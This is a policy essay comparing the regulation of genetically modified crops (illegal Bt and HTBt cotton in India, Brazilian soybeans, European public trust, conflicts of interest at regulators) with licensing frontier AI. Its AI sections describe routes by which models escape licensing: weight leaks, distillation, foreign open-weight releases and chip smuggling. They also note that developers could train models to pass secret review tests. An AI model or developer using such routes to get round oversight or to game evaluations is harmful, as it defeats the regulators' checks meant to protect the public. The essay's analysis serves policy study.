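| Approved Bt | Rs 1,489 | 4.2 | 999 kg |
| Illegal Bt, new hybrid seed | Rs 1,148 | 3.2 | 1,148 kg |
| Illegal Bt, seed from the previous crop | Rs 492 | 2.7 | 734 kg |

The last row covers seed that farmers copied from a hybrid themselves. The offspring lose much of the hybrid's vigour, and about a quarter of them lack the Bt gene because the hybrid inherited it from only one parent. Even so, this seed yielded more than an ordinary hybrid and cost less.

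Illegal hybrid seed was also a better buy than the approved kind. Until 2006 Mahyco's joint venture with Monsanto controlled the only approved gene and charged about four times the price of ordinary hybrid seed. When approved seed cost Rs 1,600 a packet, Ramaswami and colleagues asked farmers what they would pay for each kind. The median answer was Rs 880 for approved seed and about Rs 3,000 for illegal seed. The Rs 3,000 figure is probably too high, since most farmers accepted the highest price offered. A more cautious calculation gave an average of Rs 1,975. The survey covered only one season, and farmers chose their own seed, so its yield data do not prove that Navbharat's hybrids were better.

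In 2006 Andhra Pradesh imposed price controls that halved the price of approved seed, and other states followed. By then GEAC had also approved many more hybrids. The approved area almost tripled that year and the illegal area began to shrink. In 2007 illegal seed still covered 60% of the cotton land of 200 growers in another survey, in Gujarat, most likely because the state was the centre of the illegal trade. Cheaper legal seed seems to have done more to reduce illegal planting than the prosecution of Navbharat. The illegal area had grown about fiftyfold in three years despite the prosecution.

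The illegal seed raised few new safety questions, because laboratories had already tested the same gene in Mahyco's cotton. The main risk was that plants grown from saved seed would make less of the toxin and so help bollworms become resistant. Illegal seed may have contributed to the resistance that scientists first found in Gujarat in 2008. But hardly any of the surveyed farmers planted a refuge of ordinary cotton to slow resistance, whether their Bt seed was legal or not.

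### Could the states have stopped it?

The political scientist Ronald Herring doubts that any government could have controlled the seed. *Stealth seeds* (Herring, 2007) describes farmers in India and Brazil who saved, crossed, repackaged and sold GM seed beyond the reach of companies and officials. In an essay for CASI, a University of Pennsylvania centre that studies India, Herring writes that a "cottage industry" of new Bt hybrids sprang up in Gujarat after the 2001 order.

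Ramaswami and colleagues disagree. Producing hybrid cotton seed requires the right parent plants and about ten times the labour of growing cotton, because workers must pollinate each flower by hand. Millions of farmers bought the seed, but a much smaller network of seed companies, dealers and former Navbharat contract growers made it. State governments could raid these producers and seize their stock, and the law exempted only exchanges between farmers. Sellers exploited that exemption by selling seed in plain packets without receipts.

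On this account, Gujarat chose not to enforce the law. Farmers liked the seed, the gene had passed its tests, and the state's seed producers were well organised. The producers' representatives spoke of ties to politicians at a meeting the researchers attended. Illegal seed spread little in neighbouring Maharashtra, which had no hybrid seed industry of its own and was home to Mahyco's joint venture.

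The prices support Ramaswami and colleagues' argument. Illegal hybrid seed sold for nearly twice as much as ordinary hybrid seed, although it cost no more to produce. If any farmer could have made it, competition would have pushed the price down.

Herring's account fits Brazil better. Soybeans fertilise themselves, so a farmer can save seed without losing the added trait. Brazil's biosafety commission cleared Monsanto's weedkiller-tolerant soybean in 1998, but a court blocked it after a consumer group sued. Farmers in the southern state of Rio Grande do Sul smuggled in seed from Argentina, where it was legal, and multiplied it. By 2003 so much of the state's crop was GM that the federal government let farmers sell the harvest and then allowed planting one season at a time. A 2005 law made the approval permanent. Monsanto, which had lost control of the seed, collected royalties from farmers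 when they delivered their beans.

### HTBt cotton

Illegal HTBt cotton has lasted much longer than Navbharat 151, and farmers have never had a legal version to switch to. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reports that Monsanto applied for approval in 2007 and withdrew its application in 2016, during a dispute with the Indian government. Bayer, which had bought Monsanto, applied again in 2021. MPs asked in February 2025 when approval would come, and the government answered only that the Supreme Court was considering GM releases (India's Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare, *HTBt. Seeds*, 2025).

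Officials had evidence of the illegal crop years before the first national inquiry began in October 2017. Gujarat's director of agriculture seized several tonnes of suspected HTBt seed from a cotton mill in December 2008, and GEAC knew of positive tests in Andhra Pradesh by May 2010, according to FactChecker's *Top Official Wrong On Claim About Herbicide Tolerant Cotton*. The inquiry's scientists tested 13,361 leaf and seed samples and found unapproved HT cotton in about 15% of those from Andhra Pradesh, Telangana, Maharashtra and Gujarat, and in about 5% of those from Punjab, as reported in Down To Earth's *Last year, herbicide tolerant cotton was blamed for the deaths of farmers*. They traced the seed to 14 hybrids in two related groups, which suggests that a few organised breeders were behind it.

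The inquiry reported in May 2018, according to Krishak Jagat's *No state has reported the production of seed of unapproved Bt gene* (2021). The government never published the report. In July 2018, a junior minister told parliament that there had been a "few incidences" of the crop in four states (*Bt. Cotton* (2018), from the same ministry). In 2021, a journalist asked GEAC about the trade, and its member secretary replied that the states were responsible for enforcement (*India fails to weed out illegal herbicide-tolerant cotton* (2021)).

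The newest figures come from an October 2026 study by the South Asia Biotechnology Centre, supported by two seed associations that want HTBt cotton approved. Researchers surveyed farmers in 16 districts of Maharashtra, Telangana, Andhra Pradesh and Rajasthan, examined the supply chain and tested samples with ELISA, an antibody test for particular proteins. They estimated that farmers grew HTBt cotton on 6.5–7.2 million acres in 2025–26, or 24–30% of India's cotton area, according to Business Standard's *Govt should allow HTBt cotton cultivation; farmers need tech* (2026).

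The upper end of that range is doubtful, because the same acreage is 23–25% of the government's figure of about 11.5 million hectares of cotton. The study left out Gujarat, where much of the illegal seed comes from, so the national total is an extrapolation. According to *25% of cotton acres in India now grows illegal seed* (Jha, 2026), the study also reports adoption of 58% in Maharashtra and 66% in Telangana. Those shares probably describe only the districts surveyed. The two states together plant about 14 million acres of cotton, so if the shares held throughout both, they alone would have more HTBt cotton than the study estimated for the whole country.

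The sponsors also have a motive to report a high number, because their members lose sales to the illegal trade and a large illegal market strengthens the case for approval. Still, about a quarter is believable. The official inquiry had found 15% in the main states eight years earlier. A 2025 survey in Madhya Pradesh, run by Ambika Subash and not the seed industry, found that nearly half of the households surveyed had tried the seed.

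Approved cotton also carries added genes, so a positive test for a GM trait doesn't show that a sample is illegal. More importantly, nearly 42% of the samples tested carried four added genes, including one for Vip3A, an insect-killing protein that India has never approved. Navbharat 151, by contrast, contained a gene that GEAC was already studying.

Buyers take a risk because the packets carry no guarantee and a farmer whose crop fails has nobody to sue. Every household that Subash surveyed knew the seed was probably illegal. According to Down To Earth, agents recruited buyers through WhatsApp groups, and the packets came by bus without receipts. Some larger growers went back to approved seed because the illegal seed yielded less. In Bizz Buzz's *Industry urges farmers to avoid illegal cotton seeds* (2026), the seed industry warns of yields falling by more than half. That can't be the usual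 result, since by the industry's own estimates illegal sales rose from three million packets in 2020 to 12.5 million in 2025–26.

### How likely must a fine be?

Farmers buy HTBt seed mainly to save on weeding. According to the October 2026 study, manual weeding costs Rs 12,000–15,000 an acre and weedkiller costs Rs 750–850, so farmers save roughly Rs 11,000–14,000 by using weedkiller. But the seed costs more. Subash found illegal packets at Rs 1,500–2,100 and approved ones at Rs 900–1,000, and an acre takes about two packets. After that extra cost, the farmer gains roughly Rs 9,000–13,000 an acre.

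A fine deters a farmer who cares only about money if the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it exceeds the gain from breaking the law. The highest fine under the Environment (Protection) Act was Rs 100,000 until 2024 and is now Rs 1.5 million.

| Fine | Chance needed to deter a farmer with 1 acre | Chance needed to deter a farmer with 5 acres |
|---|---|---|
| Rs 25,000 | 44% | No chance is high enough |
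| Rs 100,000 | 11% | 55% |
| Rs 1.5 million | 0.7% | 3.7% |

The real chance is far below most of these figures. *Sale of Pesticides* (2019), another reply from the agriculture ministry, lists what states had seized. Maharashtra had confiscated 9,387 packets and 1,087 kg of loose seed and opened 20 police cases. Telangana had arrested 44 people and seized 29,647 "quintals" (units of 100 kg). That figure was probably in kilograms, because at the stated value the seed would otherwise be worth only about Rs 31 a kilogram, against roughly Rs 1,900 in Maharashtra. If so, the two states together seized the equivalent of about 78,000 packets. Dawn reported an estimate of 3.5 million illegal packets sold in 2017 alone, so the seizures, which may span several years, equal about 2% of one season's trade. The cases the minister described were mostly against sellers, and a farmer who only planted the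 seed had almost nothing to fear.

The top fine of Rs 1.5 million could deter small growers even if few were caught, but courts are unlikely to impose it on someone with one acre. Destroying the crop makes the penalty proportional to the size of the field. An average acre of cotton is worth about Rs 40,000 at the government's support price, so the threat of destruction would deter growers if officials destroyed a little more than one illegal field in four. The compensation promised in GEAC's 2001 order was fair to farmers who might not have known what they had bought, but it removed the deterrent.

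Fines on seed producers, by contrast, are too small to deter them. A producer who sells 100,000 packets at Rs 1,200 takes in Rs 120 million, and the highest fine would be about 1% of that. To stop these producers, officials would have to close the business, seize the parent plants or send the owners to prison.

### How AI could spread outside a licence

Frontier AI models could escape a licensing rule in similar ways. The nearest parallel to Argentina's soybeans is a model from a foreign developer. Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models, which the research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. Anyone in a country that requires licences could download such a model unless the rule also covered foreign releases and the websites that host them. If the gap is three months, each month that officials hold back a domestic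 model uses up a third of its lead.

Weights can also leak. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on an internet forum. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies kept circulating.

Someone who cannot get the weights can train another model on the original's answers, a method called distillation. In March 2023 Stanford researchers made a chatbot called Alpaca by training the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had written, for less than $600. In a small informal comparison, Alpaca did about as well as the OpenAI model. Researchers at Berkeley later found that such imitations copied a stronger model's style much better than its factual knowledge. A distilled model is a little like cotton grown from saved hybrid seed, useful but weaker than the original. OpenAI said in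 January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had distilled its models.

Developers also need chips, and smugglers supply some. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought 10,000 to several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, most likely about 140,000. Export controls raise the price of chips and limit the quantity, much as raids do with illegal seed.

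When there are only a few developers, all of them well known, officials would almost certainly notice an unlicensed frontier release, so the size of the penalty matters more than the chance of detection. Suppose releasing a model a month early is worth $100 million to a company. A fine of $1 million a day, the minimum in the proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would cost it $30 million, so the company would gain by releasing early even if it was certain to pay.

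### Where the comparison breaks down

Copying an AI model is easier than copying a seed, but making a frontier model is much harder than making a seed. Training one takes tens of thousands of scarce chips, which only a few companies design and make, and data centres that are difficult to hide. Ramaswami and colleagues argued that Gujarat could have controlled illegal cotton by going after its producers. That argument is stronger for frontier training, but weaker for people who adapt and run models, because they need far less equipment.

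A company can also cut off access to a hosted model at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but Gujarat had no equally quick way to remove 11,000 acres of cotton.

Open weights are the hardest case. Farmers who want the full yield must buy new hybrid seed every year, so a government that fails to stop the trade one season can try again the next. It gets no second chance with model weights, because copies are exact and never wear out. A released model falls behind newer ones, but years later it can still do everything it could on the day of its release.

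### Do bans fail, or only weak ones?

A ban on a profitable product that people can copy seems to fail where demand is strong and nobody enforces it, as happened with Indian cotton and Brazilian soybeans, but other bans have largely held. French farmers have grown almost no Bt maize since their government banned it in 2008, although the crop is legal across the border in Spain. In India, nobody has reported illegal Bt brinjal on anything like the scale of illegal cotton, probably because no network of seed producers took it up. In 2019 a group that promotes organic farming reported a grower in the Fatehabad district of Haryana, and a strip test on a sample was positive for the Bt gene, according to Mongabay India's *No country for regulation of genetically engineered crops* (2019). The agriculture minister spoke of suspected cases of Bt brinjal and HT cotton in five states (Genetic Literacy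 Project's *India says it will take appropriate action to stop farmers* (2019)).

Telangana arrested sellers of unapproved cotton seed and banned the weedkiller glyphosate on cropland. The share of its seed samples that tested positive for the HT trait fell from 22% in 2017 to 3% in 2019. But by 2025–26, the seed industry's researchers found HTBt cotton on two-thirds of the cotton land they surveyed there. The raids may have worked only while they lasted, or the trade may have moved out of the shops that inspectors visited. Glyphosate use in India rose by 29% in the last year, from 27.7 to 35.6 million litres.

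The second reading fits the cases better, but it leaves out the effect of demand on enforcement. Gujarat's government left illegal cotton alone because farmers wanted it. In 2019, members of a farmers' organisation in Maharashtra, once a state with little illegal seed, openly sowed HTBt cotton in protest. A government that bans a popular product should expect its officials to lose interest in enforcing the ban. A rule that binds a handful of AI developers would be easier to keep enforcing than one that requires officials to pursue everyone who has downloaded a model.

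A legal alternative can also reduce illegal use. India's illegal Bt cotton lost ground when approved seed became cheaper and more varied, while HTBt cotton, which has no approved rival, has kept spreading. An AI regulator could similarly give most users little reason to look for an unlicensed model by deciding quickly and allowing a hosted version with safeguards. This would not stop people who want a model without safeguards.

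## Does an approval process earn public trust?

Governments usually hope that official approval will keep bad products off the market and also make people readier to buy the approved ones and less inclined to protest. From the early 1990s, selling a GM crop in Europe or planting one in a field trial required authorisation. Marris, Wynne and colleagues (2001), in *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe*, write that industry and the European Commission hoped these rules would also prevent public opposition. But opposition came within months of the first GM soybeans.

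### How Europeans turned against GM food

On 20 March 1996 the British government, which had insisted for years that beef was safe, announced that mad cow disease (BSE) had probably spread to people. Two weeks later the European Commission authorised imports of Monsanto's weedkiller-tolerant soybean. The first American shipments arrived in November, with GM and ordinary beans mixed together, and Greenpeace launched a campaign across Europe. The French newspaper Libération put "Beware of mad soya!" on its front page. In December the Commission announced that it would authorise a Bt maize, although only France had been willing to vote for it. In February 1997 the press reported the cloning of Dolly the sheep, and within days it was discussing human cloning.

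The British public stayed calm about GM food for longer. A labelled GM tomato paste sold well at two supermarket chains. In August 1998 the scientist Arpad Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats in his tests. The following February, scientists from several countries protested at a Greenpeace event about how he had been treated, and GM food stayed in the news for months. By July 1999 three big supermarket chains had removed all GM products because so many customers had called. The social psychologist Gaskell (2000) argues in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* that the chains wanted to protect their market position and were not acting mainly on safety grounds. But shoppers in his team's focus groups took the withdrawals as proof that they had been eating something unsafe for years.

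Interviewers for Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, repeatedly asked whether GM food should be encouraged. The table shows the percentage who agreed, excluding people with no opinion, using figures from the European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* (2010). The countries where support fell most between 1996 and 1999 come first.

| Country | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 | 2010 |
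|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 49 | 21 | 26 | 14 | 10 |
| Belgium | 57 | 40 | 39 | 28 | 28 |
| Portugal | 63 | 47 | 56 | 56 | 37 |
| United Kingdom | 52 | 37 | 46 | 35 | 44 |
| Luxembourg | 44 | 29 | 26 | 16 | 19 |
| France | 43 | 28 | 28 | 23 | 16 |
| Ireland | 57 | 45 | 57 | 43 | 37 |
| Italy | 51 | 42 | 35 | 42 | 24 |
| Spain | 66 | 58 | 61 | 53 | 35 |
| Finland | 65 | 57 | 56 | 38 | 30 |
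| Netherlands | 59 | 53 | 52 | 27 | 30 |
| Germany | 47 | 42 | 40 | 22 | 22 |
| Sweden | 35 | 33 | 41 | 24 | 28 |
| Denmark | 33 | 33 | 35 | 31 | 32 |
| Austria | 22 | 26 | 33 | 24 | 23 |

Support fell in 13 of the 15 countries in those three years. Press coverage alone does not explain the pattern. Support fell slightly more in Belgium and Portugal than in Britain, and it fell nine points in Italy even though there was hardly any public debate there until mid-1999.

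By 2002, while the EU was approving no GM crops, support had recovered somewhat in eight countries. Stricter rules on authorisation, labelling and tracing took effect in 2004, and the new European Food Safety Authority began to assess every application. By 2010 support was lower than in 2002 in all 15 countries, although it should have risen if a more demanding process earned trust. Part of that fall may come from a change in the survey's wording. In 1999 interviewers described GM food as a use of modern biotechnology that might, for example, add protein, and by 2005 they described it as altering a plant's genes. Between 2005 and 2010, when the description barely changed, support fell in eight countries and rose in five.

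The 2005 survey reported in *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* (Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues, 2006) also asked people what would persuade them to buy GM food. Of those surveyed, 56% said they would buy it if it were healthier and 51% if it contained less pesticide residue. Only 44% said they would buy it because the relevant authorities had approved it, and 48% said they would not. Of the five reasons offered, only a lower price persuaded fewer people.

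Europeans now worry less about GM food than about several other food safety issues. In Eurobarometer's *Food safety in the EU* (2025), people chose up to five main concerns from the food topics they had heard of. A quarter chose GM ingredients, the ninth most common choice of 15, and 39% chose pesticide residues. Only 9% chose new techniques such as genome editing, but far fewer people had heard of those. About 70% trusted their national authorities and the EU institutions on food risks. Trust made little difference to concern about GM ingredients, which worried 24% of people who trusted the EU institutions and 29% of those who did not.

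### What people asked in focus groups

Surveys show how many people object to GM crops, but not why. Marris and colleagues held 55 discussion sessions in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom between September 1998 and October 1999. They chose participants who seemed likely to disagree. They expected national differences but heard much the same arguments in every country, and in Britain both before and after the 1999 press campaign.

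Participants knew little about genetics and readily said so, but few of their objections rested on a mistake about genes. They asked why anyone needed GM crops, who would benefit and who had decided to develop them. They wanted to know whether regulators could stand up to large companies, and who would be responsible if something went wrong. They also knew from everyday experience that bees fly from field to field and that people do not follow rules perfectly. Several groups asked how long a Bt crop would work before insects adapted to it, as the pink bollworm later did in India.

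Marris and colleagues found that participants saw mad cow disease as typical of how authorities behaved, while many officials treated it as an unlucky exception and blamed it for the distrust. In the participants' experience, authorities said that a product was safe, admitted no uncertainty and acted only after a scandal. Participants took it for granted that science could not foresee everything, so they did not ask for zero risk, but they distrusted institutions that claimed it could.

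They were more favourable to GM medicines, partly because sick people need them. They also believed that medicines are better tested, come with better information and are monitored after sale. This is some of the best evidence in favour of approval, because it suggests that people give credit to a process they believe is thorough.

Focus groups cannot show how common a view is. Participants also grew more hostile as they talked because nobody in the room could answer their questions, so a different format might have produced milder views. Most Europeans did not want to make these decisions themselves. In the 2005 survey, about six in ten preferred to leave decisions on science and technology to experts using scientific evidence, and only about a quarter wanted the public's views to prevail.

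### Would better information have changed minds?

Many scientists thought that people opposed GM food because they did not understand it, and two studies from 2019 provide some support for this. Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that the strongest opponents in the United States, France and Germany knew the least about genetics but thought they knew the most. In a study by Jonathon McPhetres and colleagues, students who took five weeks of lessons on the science of genetic modification became more positive about GM food and more willing to eat it.

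Shorter messages have done worse. In an experiment reported in 2003, Joachim Scholderer and Lynn Frewer gave people in Denmark, Germany, Italy and Britain several kinds of information about GM foods. None of it improved attitudes, and people who received it chose GM products less often than people who received none. The most likely explanation is that the material reminded people of doubts they already had. In a related study, Frewer, Scholderer and Lone Bredahl found that people's views of GM food largely determined whether they trusted the source of the information, rather than the reverse. If so, a regulator may lose trust by approving an unpopular product.

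Gaskell and colleagues found a similar pattern without an experiment. People who had heard of gene therapy supported it more than people who had not, but support for GM food was the same whether or not people had heard of it. Europeans also knew more about biology in 2005 than in 2002, and trusted scientists and the biotechnology industry more than in 1999, yet support for GM food had fallen.

A comparison of the United States, Canada and Europe doesn't support the idea that a stricter approval process reassures people. Americans saw GM food as much more beneficial and less risky than Europeans did, although the US government only invited companies to consult it before selling a GM food. Canada required a safety assessment, yet Canadians held much the same views as Europeans. The comparison doesn't prove that formal approval harms public trust, because these countries differed in too many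 other ways, including their experience of mad cow disease.

Teaching probably helps people who are willing to spend weeks learning. But a regulator mostly communicates through short announcements, and genetics lessons do not cover who benefits from a crop or who will pay if it causes damage.

### Asking the public in Britain and India

In 2003 the British government held a public debate called GM Nation? alongside a scientific review and an economic study. The organisers counted hundreds of meetings between 3 June and 18 July, from the Scottish islands to Cornwall. They received about 37,000 questionnaires, and more than half of the respondents said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain.

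Biotechnology companies dismissed the result. "Public meetings do not equal public opinion," their spokesman Paul Rylott said, according to GMWatch's *Most Britons oppose GM crops*. He had a point, since the meetings were open to anyone and committed opponents had the strongest reason to attend. Independent evaluators surveyed a representative sample that summer. A little over a third opposed GM food, about one in eight supported it, and most of the others had no firm view.

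The organisers had foreseen the problem and recruited 77 people with no history of involvement to meet in small groups, read about the subject and meet again. The recruits were more open-minded at first than the crowds at the public meetings, but they too grew more worried as they learned more. Rylott's objection therefore explains the strength of opposition at the open meetings, but not why the recruits became more doubtful.

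Many participants in Britain's public debate on GM crops suspected that the government had already made up its mind. They had reason to, because the debate closed about three months before the first results of the Farm Scale Evaluations, the best evidence available on GM crops and British wildlife. Support for GM food in Britain was 11 points lower in 2005 than in 2002, though a change in the survey question makes the drop hard to interpret. By 2010 support had nearly recovered.

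India's 2010 hearings on Bt brinjal were also public meetings, so they were no more reliable as a sample of opinion, although Ramesh, the minister who held them, stressed that all sections of society took part. But they influenced the decision much more. Officials filmed the hearings and released the recordings. Ramesh recalled that one speaker accused him of being an agent of the multinational behind the crop. He hoped the moratorium would give India time to set up an independent regulator and build wider agreement on GM crops, but four years later he wrote that neither had happened, even in part.

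Participants in the Indian hearings could see that their minister was listening, while participants in Britain doubted that their government was. But the Indian hearings did not produce lasting trust either, because they were a one-time event and the same regulator continued as before.

### Did labels calm or feed suspicion?

Companies feared that a GM label would look like a warning. Participants in the European focus groups wanted labels for reasons besides avoiding a health risk. They wanted to be able to boycott a product to send its maker a message. They also thought labels would help authorities trace harm and remove a product from sale, and would show that the companies had "nothing to hide".

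The tomato paste in British shops shows that a label need not put buyers off, at least before a controversy starts. Labels may even improve attitudes. Vermont began to require GM labels in July 2016, and Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk compared opinion there and in the rest of the United States before and after. Opposition to GM food fell by 19% in Vermont relative to the other states. The finding covers one small state over a short period, but it contradicts the prediction that labels would cause alarm.

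In Europe, by contrast, support for GM food did not rise after the EU required labels on some products in 1997 and on many more in 2004. Most supermarkets avoided the labelled products, so shoppers seldom had a choice. Charles Noussair and colleagues found in 2004 that the supermarkets had probably overreacted. When French shoppers bid real money for food, about 35% refused GM products at any price, 42% would buy them if they were cheap enough, and the rest did not mind.

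The EU will soon test the opposite approach, because food from its new category of lightly edited plants will need no GM label. The European Commission's 2010 survey offers some support for this, since 55% of respondents supported apples with an added gene from wild apples and only 33% supported apples with a gene from another species. But people in the focus groups resented that GM soya had arrived unannounced as much as they resented the technology. People could react the same way if they learn that they have been eating edited food for years.

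### Trust in AI companies and governments

Many people want governments to regulate AI but doubt that they can. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 62% of American adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. In a Gallup poll that spring, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety even if the rules slowed development, and 72% wanted independent experts to run safety tests. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in 2025 that 72% of people would feel more comfortable with AI if laws governed it, and that 88% thought it important that authorities could stop the use of a harmful AI product.

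The AI poll answers describe what people expect from regulation in general, whereas the Europeans who said in 2005 that official approval would not persuade them to buy GM food were judging a system that already existed. All the AI polls came before June 2026, when the US government first took two models off the market, so they cannot show how people react to a real review.

Many people use AI every day, which should help it gain public acceptance. By contrast, the first GM crops mainly helped farmers and seed companies, and shoppers saw no benefit to themselves. A 47-country study published in 2025 by the University of Melbourne and KPMG found that 66% of people used AI regularly, though only 46% were willing to trust it. Similarly, Europeans in the 2005 Eurobarometer survey thought gene therapy risky but supported it because it was useful. Europeans are still less enthusiastic about AI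 than about many other technologies. According to Trust-IT Services' *The role of science communication in the EU*, 55% expected AI to have a positive effect, compared with 87% for renewable energy.

People also get angry with a regulator when they lose a product they benefit from. Few Indian shoppers noticed that they could not buy Bt brinjal, but people who relied on Anthropic's Fable 5 noticed when it disappeared for 19 days. An AI regulator can therefore lose trust quickly by blocking a model as well as by approving a bad one.

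### How much can a regulator keep secret?

The White House has not published its framework for reviewing frontier models. Part of it should stay secret, because a developer who knew the exact test questions could train a model to pass them without making it safer, and a detailed account of a model's hacking ability could help attackers.

Officials can keep some details secret without hiding the whole process. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, points to export controls, under which the government long published the encryption strength or computing performance that triggered a review but kept its assessment methods classified. She proposes that officials do the same for AI by naming the abilities that trigger a review. They could also publish yearly figures on how many models they reviewed, how long the reviews took and how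 they ended. Companies can design models to stay just below a published threshold, so officials would need to be able to revise it.

In August, about 100 organisations had early access to restricted models, and nobody outside the process knew how officials had chosen them. This secrecy gives people reason to ask who benefits, as focus groups did about GM crops. It also makes a review less reassuring. De Mooy notes that companies may want to advertise that a model has completed the government's review. Customers cannot tell what that means without knowing what the review covered or whether any model has ever done badly in it.

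Publishing safety data does not guarantee public trust. When India's regulator published the safety dossier on Bt brinjal, critics used it to attack the crop. But publication also let other scientists see which criticisms were weak and which gaps were real. Outsiders cannot do the same for an AI review if they know almost nothing about it.

### When approval does help

Approval on its own has not created confidence in GM food. Europe's public was among the most sceptical in the world despite having one of the strictest approval systems, and fewer than half of Europeans said official approval would persuade them to buy GM food.

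There is better evidence that people make regulation a condition for accepting something they already consider useful. In the 2010 survey, 15% of Europeans approved of non-embryonic stem cell research without special laws, and another 54% approved if strict laws regulated it. For synthetic biology, which few people had heard of, the figures were 3% and 36%. "Strict laws" is an easy answer to give in an interview, so these numbers probably overstate how much a law would change people's views. Still, they fit what the focus groups said about medicines.

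An AI licence is most likely to reassure people who can see a benefit for themselves and some sign that the regulator is independent of the companies. Marris and colleagues concluded that institutions would also have to admit past errors and uncertainty, explain how they had weighed competing interests, and punish fraud heavily, consistently over years and across different fields. The withdrawal of Fable 5 could have shown the public that the US government will act when it sees a danger. But officials never published their evidence or the standard the model had to meet, so the public could not tell whether they were being careful or retaliating against Anthropic.

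## Who influences the regulator, and who gains from the rules?

Regulatory capture means that a regulator serves the companies it regulates, or another organised group, more than the public. Supporters and opponents of GM crops both accuse regulators of it, but they often mean different things. An expert who advises the regulator may have a stake in the product. A regulator without its own laboratories has to rely on the developer's data and on specialists who may share the developer's outlook. Rules can be so expensive to follow that only large firms can comply, which protects those firms even if every official is honest. Politicians or campaigners can also press for the decision they want.

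### Experts with a stake in the crop

Many of the Indians qualified to judge GM crops also worked on developing them. According to Down To Earth's *How competent is Indian science?*, C. D. Mayee, at one time co-chair of the regulator, GEAC, also sat on the board of ISAAA, which promotes GM crops and receives money from Monsanto and Mahyco. Ananda Kumar, another GEAC member, ran a public research centre that was developing its own Bt brinjal. The Department of Biotechnology, which exists partly to promote biotechnology, nominated GEAC's co-chair.

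The expert committee that cleared Mahyco's Bt brinjal in 2009 had similar problems. Campaigners told the Centre for Science and Environment that a third of the committee's 16 members had at some time had links with Mahyco or with organisations that supported it. This claim does not distinguish close ties from distant ones. The attendance record is clearer. Two members came to neither of the committee's two meetings. The two officials from the food safety authority came only to the second and took no part in the discussion, although the crop would have been India's first GM food.

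P. M. Bhargava, who dissented on GEAC, made a more serious allegation in a letter to the environment minister. He wrote that the committee's chair, Arjula Reddy, had phoned him in confidence before the decision, agreed that eight further tests were necessary, and admitted to being under "tremendous pressure" from the agriculture minister, GEAC and the industry.

Reddy denied most of this in a written reply, which the Committee on Agriculture's *Fifty-ninth Report* (2014) reproduces. He said that the eight tests were not in GEAC's protocols and that he had never agreed they were needed. He also said that GEAC's office had phoned to hurry him because he was late, but that neither the minister nor the industry had asked him to approve the crop.

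Only two people heard the call, and Bhargava's accounts of it differ. He named the agriculture minister in his 2009 letter, but in December 2010 he told members of parliament that he had not asked Reddy which minister it was. The government's inquiry did not settle the matter. The agriculture ministry, whose minister Bhargava had accused, wrote to both men and then declared Bhargava unreliable. The parliamentary committee asked for an independent investigation in 2012 and again in March 2014, when the government had still not held one. The evidence supports only what both men agreed on, that GEAC had hurried the chair.

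The same parliamentary committee complained that one group of people both developed and approved GM crops. The government replied that about 60 experts examined each application, most of them from public institutions, and that some 3,000 people in India worked on GM research and testing. From that many, it could have found 16 with no link to Mahyco, but it would have been much harder to find 16 with no interest in the technology's success.

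### Advice copied from a lobby group

After halting Bt brinjal, the environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, asked six national science academies for advice independent of GEAC. They held one meeting, at which about 50 scientists favoured GM crops and half a dozen raised concerns, a participant told Down To Earth. Their report, published in September 2010, had no references. Campaigners soon found that parts of it came word for word from a government newsletter article by Ananda Kumar, a GEAC member. Parts of Kumar's article came in turn from a report by ISAAA, a body that Mahyco helped to fund.

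The leading academy apologised for the copying, according to *Indian science academies rebuked in Bt brinjal debate* (2010), but its president called it a "slip" that should not lead to inaction. The academies' revised report that December gave much the same advice. Later evidence from feeding studies and from Bangladesh mostly supports the academies' view on safety. But the copying had given Ramesh a good reason to ignore them, and the halt continued.

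India has been slow to write rules on conflicts of interest. The Supreme Court judges who disagreed about GM mustard in *Gene Campaign & Another versus Union of India & Others* (2024) agreed that the government must check experts' records and make them declare conflicts. In December 2024 the environment ministry proposed rules that would require GEAC's expert members to declare their interests in writing and stay out of decisions in which they have a stake, according to The Week's *Govt moves to tighten rules for transparency in GM crop panel decisions* (2025).

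Under the draft, a member with a conflict could still give professional advice if the committee asked for it. Campaigners raised a better objection in Down To Earth's *Objections raised over Centre's proposed changes to verify conflict of interest*. A crop developer who leaves the room when GEAC discusses their own crop still helps decide how strictly the committee tests other crops, and those decisions set the standard their own crop will face later. The campaigners wanted to exclude developers altogether, which would remove the conflict but also much of the expertise.

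GEAC also depends on data that applicants supply. When the director of the National Institute of Nutrition reviewed three of Mahyco's toxicity studies, he noted that the laboratory had not checked whether the brinjal it received was genetically modified, which a simple test for the Bt protein would have shown. If the company had sent the wrong samples, even by accident, the animals would have eaten ordinary brinjal and the study would have shown nothing about the modified crop.

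### Conflicts of interest at Europe's food safety authority

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has faced the same complaints and more outside scrutiny. In 2008 the head of its GMO unit left for Syngenta, a company that makes GM crops. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU bodies, concluded in 2011 that EFSA had not properly examined the potential conflict of interest, and asked it to tighten its rules. In May 2012 the chair of EFSA's management board resigned to work for the International Life Sciences Institute, a research body funded by food and biotechnology companies. That month the European Parliament postponed its approval of EFSA's accounts, partly because of such cases.

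In 2012 the European Court of Auditors found that none of the four agencies it examined, including EFSA, managed conflicts of interest adequately, although it rated the policies of EFSA and the medicines agency as more advanced than those of the other two. In 2015 the Ombudsman told EFSA to make university experts declare their universities' financial links with industry as well as their own.

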